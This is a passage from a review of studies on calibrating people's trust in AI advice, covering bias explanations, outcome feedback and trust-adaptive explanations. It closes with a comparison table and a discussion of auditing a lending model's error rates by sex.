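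The researchers found no sign that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, though they couldn't fit a reliable statistical model to test this. Participants did not find out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The study also measured only what people reported, not whether they would have followed the AI.

Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, put warnings in the AI's explanations. The AI helped 160 people estimate the calories in 15 dishes. Participants guessed, saw the AI's answer and explanation, said whether they thought the AI was better at the task, and chose between its answer and their own. The explanations were either plain or emphasised the AI's confidence, how it had reached its answer, or possible bias. One bias explanation included a note that only Western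 people, none of them chefs, had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry.

The researchers counted trust as appropriate if people correctly believed that they or the AI was better on that dish and chose the better one. This happened in 55% of rounds with the bias explanations and 42% with the plain ones. The other two kinds of explanation did no better than the plain ones.

The effect on decisions was much smaller. People often chose the better option even though they had indicated that the other was better. Including these rounds, people chose the better option 77% of the time with the bias explanations and 75% with the plain ones. Being open about bias seems mainly to have brought people's stated beliefs into line with their choices.

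Mehrotra and colleagues also report that the bias explanations worked by raising trust. One participant took the AI's openness about bias as a reason to trust it over their own common sense. That may be harmless when the warning is about curry, but it would be a bad reaction to a warning that a lending model treats women unfairly. The experiment can't show how people would react to such a warning, because its "bias" consisted of gaps in the food data that disadvantaged nobody.

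### Telling people what happened

People could judge a system by its record if someone showed it to them. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared such feedback with explanations in two experiments with a total of 1,511 people.

Participants saw information about couples who had met through speed dating and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw a model's estimates and could revise their own. Some participants learned the actual outcome after each revised estimate. Others saw a chart of what mattered most to the model, either in general or for that couple. The rest got both or neither.

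The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's estimate. Someone who starts at 40%, sees an estimate of 80% and moves to 60% has gone halfway. Feedback increased this movement by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller effects, which were not reliable. Feedback also made people's estimates slightly more accurate, but the improvement was statistically significant in only one experiment.

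Ahn and colleagues looked for the reason in people's more extreme reactions. With feedback, people moved past the model's estimate in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without it. They moved away from the estimate in 7% of cases, compared with 3% without feedback. The researchers call the first reaction overtrust and the second undertrust, and argue that both hurt performance.

However, going past the model's estimate can reduce the average error, because a couple either has a second date or doesn't. If the model correctly estimates an 80% chance, someone who answers 80% will be off by 32 points on average, while someone who answers 100% will be off by only 20. Ahn and colleagues measured accuracy this way, and their results suggest that moderate overshooting did no harm. Participants still had a reason to stay at 80%, because their bonus depended on the square of the error, which penalises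 large misses more heavily.

The weight people give to advice also doesn't show whether their trust is calibrated, because it would rise even if feedback made people rely more on right and wrong estimates alike. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, feedback helped people tell a language model that was always right from one that was always wrong, which is better evidence on this point.

A loan officer would also have to wait much longer for feedback. She might learn after two years that someone she approved has defaulted. The bank could shorten the wait by having her practise on old loans whose outcomes it already knows.

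### Adapting to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed what people saw according to how much they trusted the AI at that moment, unlike the methods so far, which treat everyone alike. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. After each problem, they saw the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

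These ratings predicted what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

If someone's trust fell below 5, the system added an explanation supporting its next answer. If it rose above 8, the system gave reasons why the answer might be wrong, which the researchers call a counter-explanation. They tested the two kinds of explanation separately and then together.

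The supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Final decisions also became more accurate in both situations. These percentages cover only problems where people and the AI disagreed at first. Showing explanations every time worked less well, and showing supporting ones every time made doctors' decisions worse. With the science questions, a ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance. When trust was low, showing a message that the AI was thinking did not help.

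The groups were small, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, so part of their benefit may have come from slowing people down. People had to rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but the estimates weren't good enough.

This approach could also backfire when a user's low trust is justified. If the loan officer distrusts a model because it keeps refusing creditworthy applicants, showing her more arguments for its refusals could lead her to trust it more than she should.

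### Trust, reliance or accuracy

The table shows what each method changed. "Accuracy" refers to people's final decisions.

| Method | Self-reported trust | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels (Fregosi and colleagues) | Not measured | People followed confident advice more, even when it was wrong | Up 20 points with fitting labels, 2 with misleading ones |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | No clear change | Less overreliance on one of two choices | No overall change |
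| Deciding first (Spillner and colleagues) | No overall change | More overreliance | No comparison reported |
| Warning beforehand (Ventura and colleagues) | Small, inconsistent change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Openness about bias (Mehrotra and colleagues) | No clear change in ratings | Choices matched beliefs more often | Little sign of a gain |
| Outcome feedback (Ahn and colleagues) | Not the main measure | More weight on advice | Small gain, clear in one of two experiments |
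| Adapting to trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Decided what people saw | Less under- and overreliance at low and high trust | Higher at low and high trust |

A bank that wants better decisions should therefore be wary of evidence about trust or reliance alone. Cognitive forcing made people follow wrong advice less often, but it didn't make them more accurate overall. It would be more useful where following wrong advice does much more harm than missing an opportunity, such as when a bad loan costs the bank ten times what a good one earns.

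### Why bias needs figures by group

All these methods are meant to help the loan officer judge one file at a time. Bias is a pattern across many files, so a method can work well on single files without revealing it. The uneven model described at the start is right for 95% of men and 70% of women, and its overall accuracy is 90%. If it shows 90% confidence for every applicant, its scores are calibrated overall but 20 points too high for women.

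Deciding first may help the officer catch a mistake in one woman's file, but it won't show the officer that such mistakes are more common among women. Feedback could mislead her, because it covers only the applicants she approves. If the few women among them are unusually safe borrowers, their repayments would make the model look especially reliable on women.

Researchers have also tried to make users less biased or more alert to bias, with little clear success. Taking an implicit association test did not clearly help people resist a biased hiring AI. Bias warnings seemed to help in parole decisions, but that result could have been due to chance.

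With error rates by group, the officer would know where to look for mistakes. Checking all 200 women's files could uncover 60 of the model's 100 mistakes, while checking 200 files at random would uncover about 20. She would still have to find the mistakes herself, and treating women's files differently could raise legal problems.

The bank can do more with these figures than an officer can, because it can repair the model or stop using it. It can also audit the model without waiting for an officer to become suspicious, by comparing the results for large numbers of men and women. With 100 checked decisions about each sex, the uneven model would make about 5 mistakes about men and 30 about women, which is hard to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller gap, such as error rates of 5% and 8%, the bank would need about 1,050 checked decisions about each sex. An officer who sees 20 files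 at a time has no realistic chance of noticing a gap that small.

An audit also needs data on outcomes, which the bank lacks for applicants it refused. It can compare approval rates without that data, but a gap in approval rates doesn't show which refusals were mistakes. To identify mistakes, the bank could approve a small random sample of applicants its model would refuse, and accept that some of them will default.
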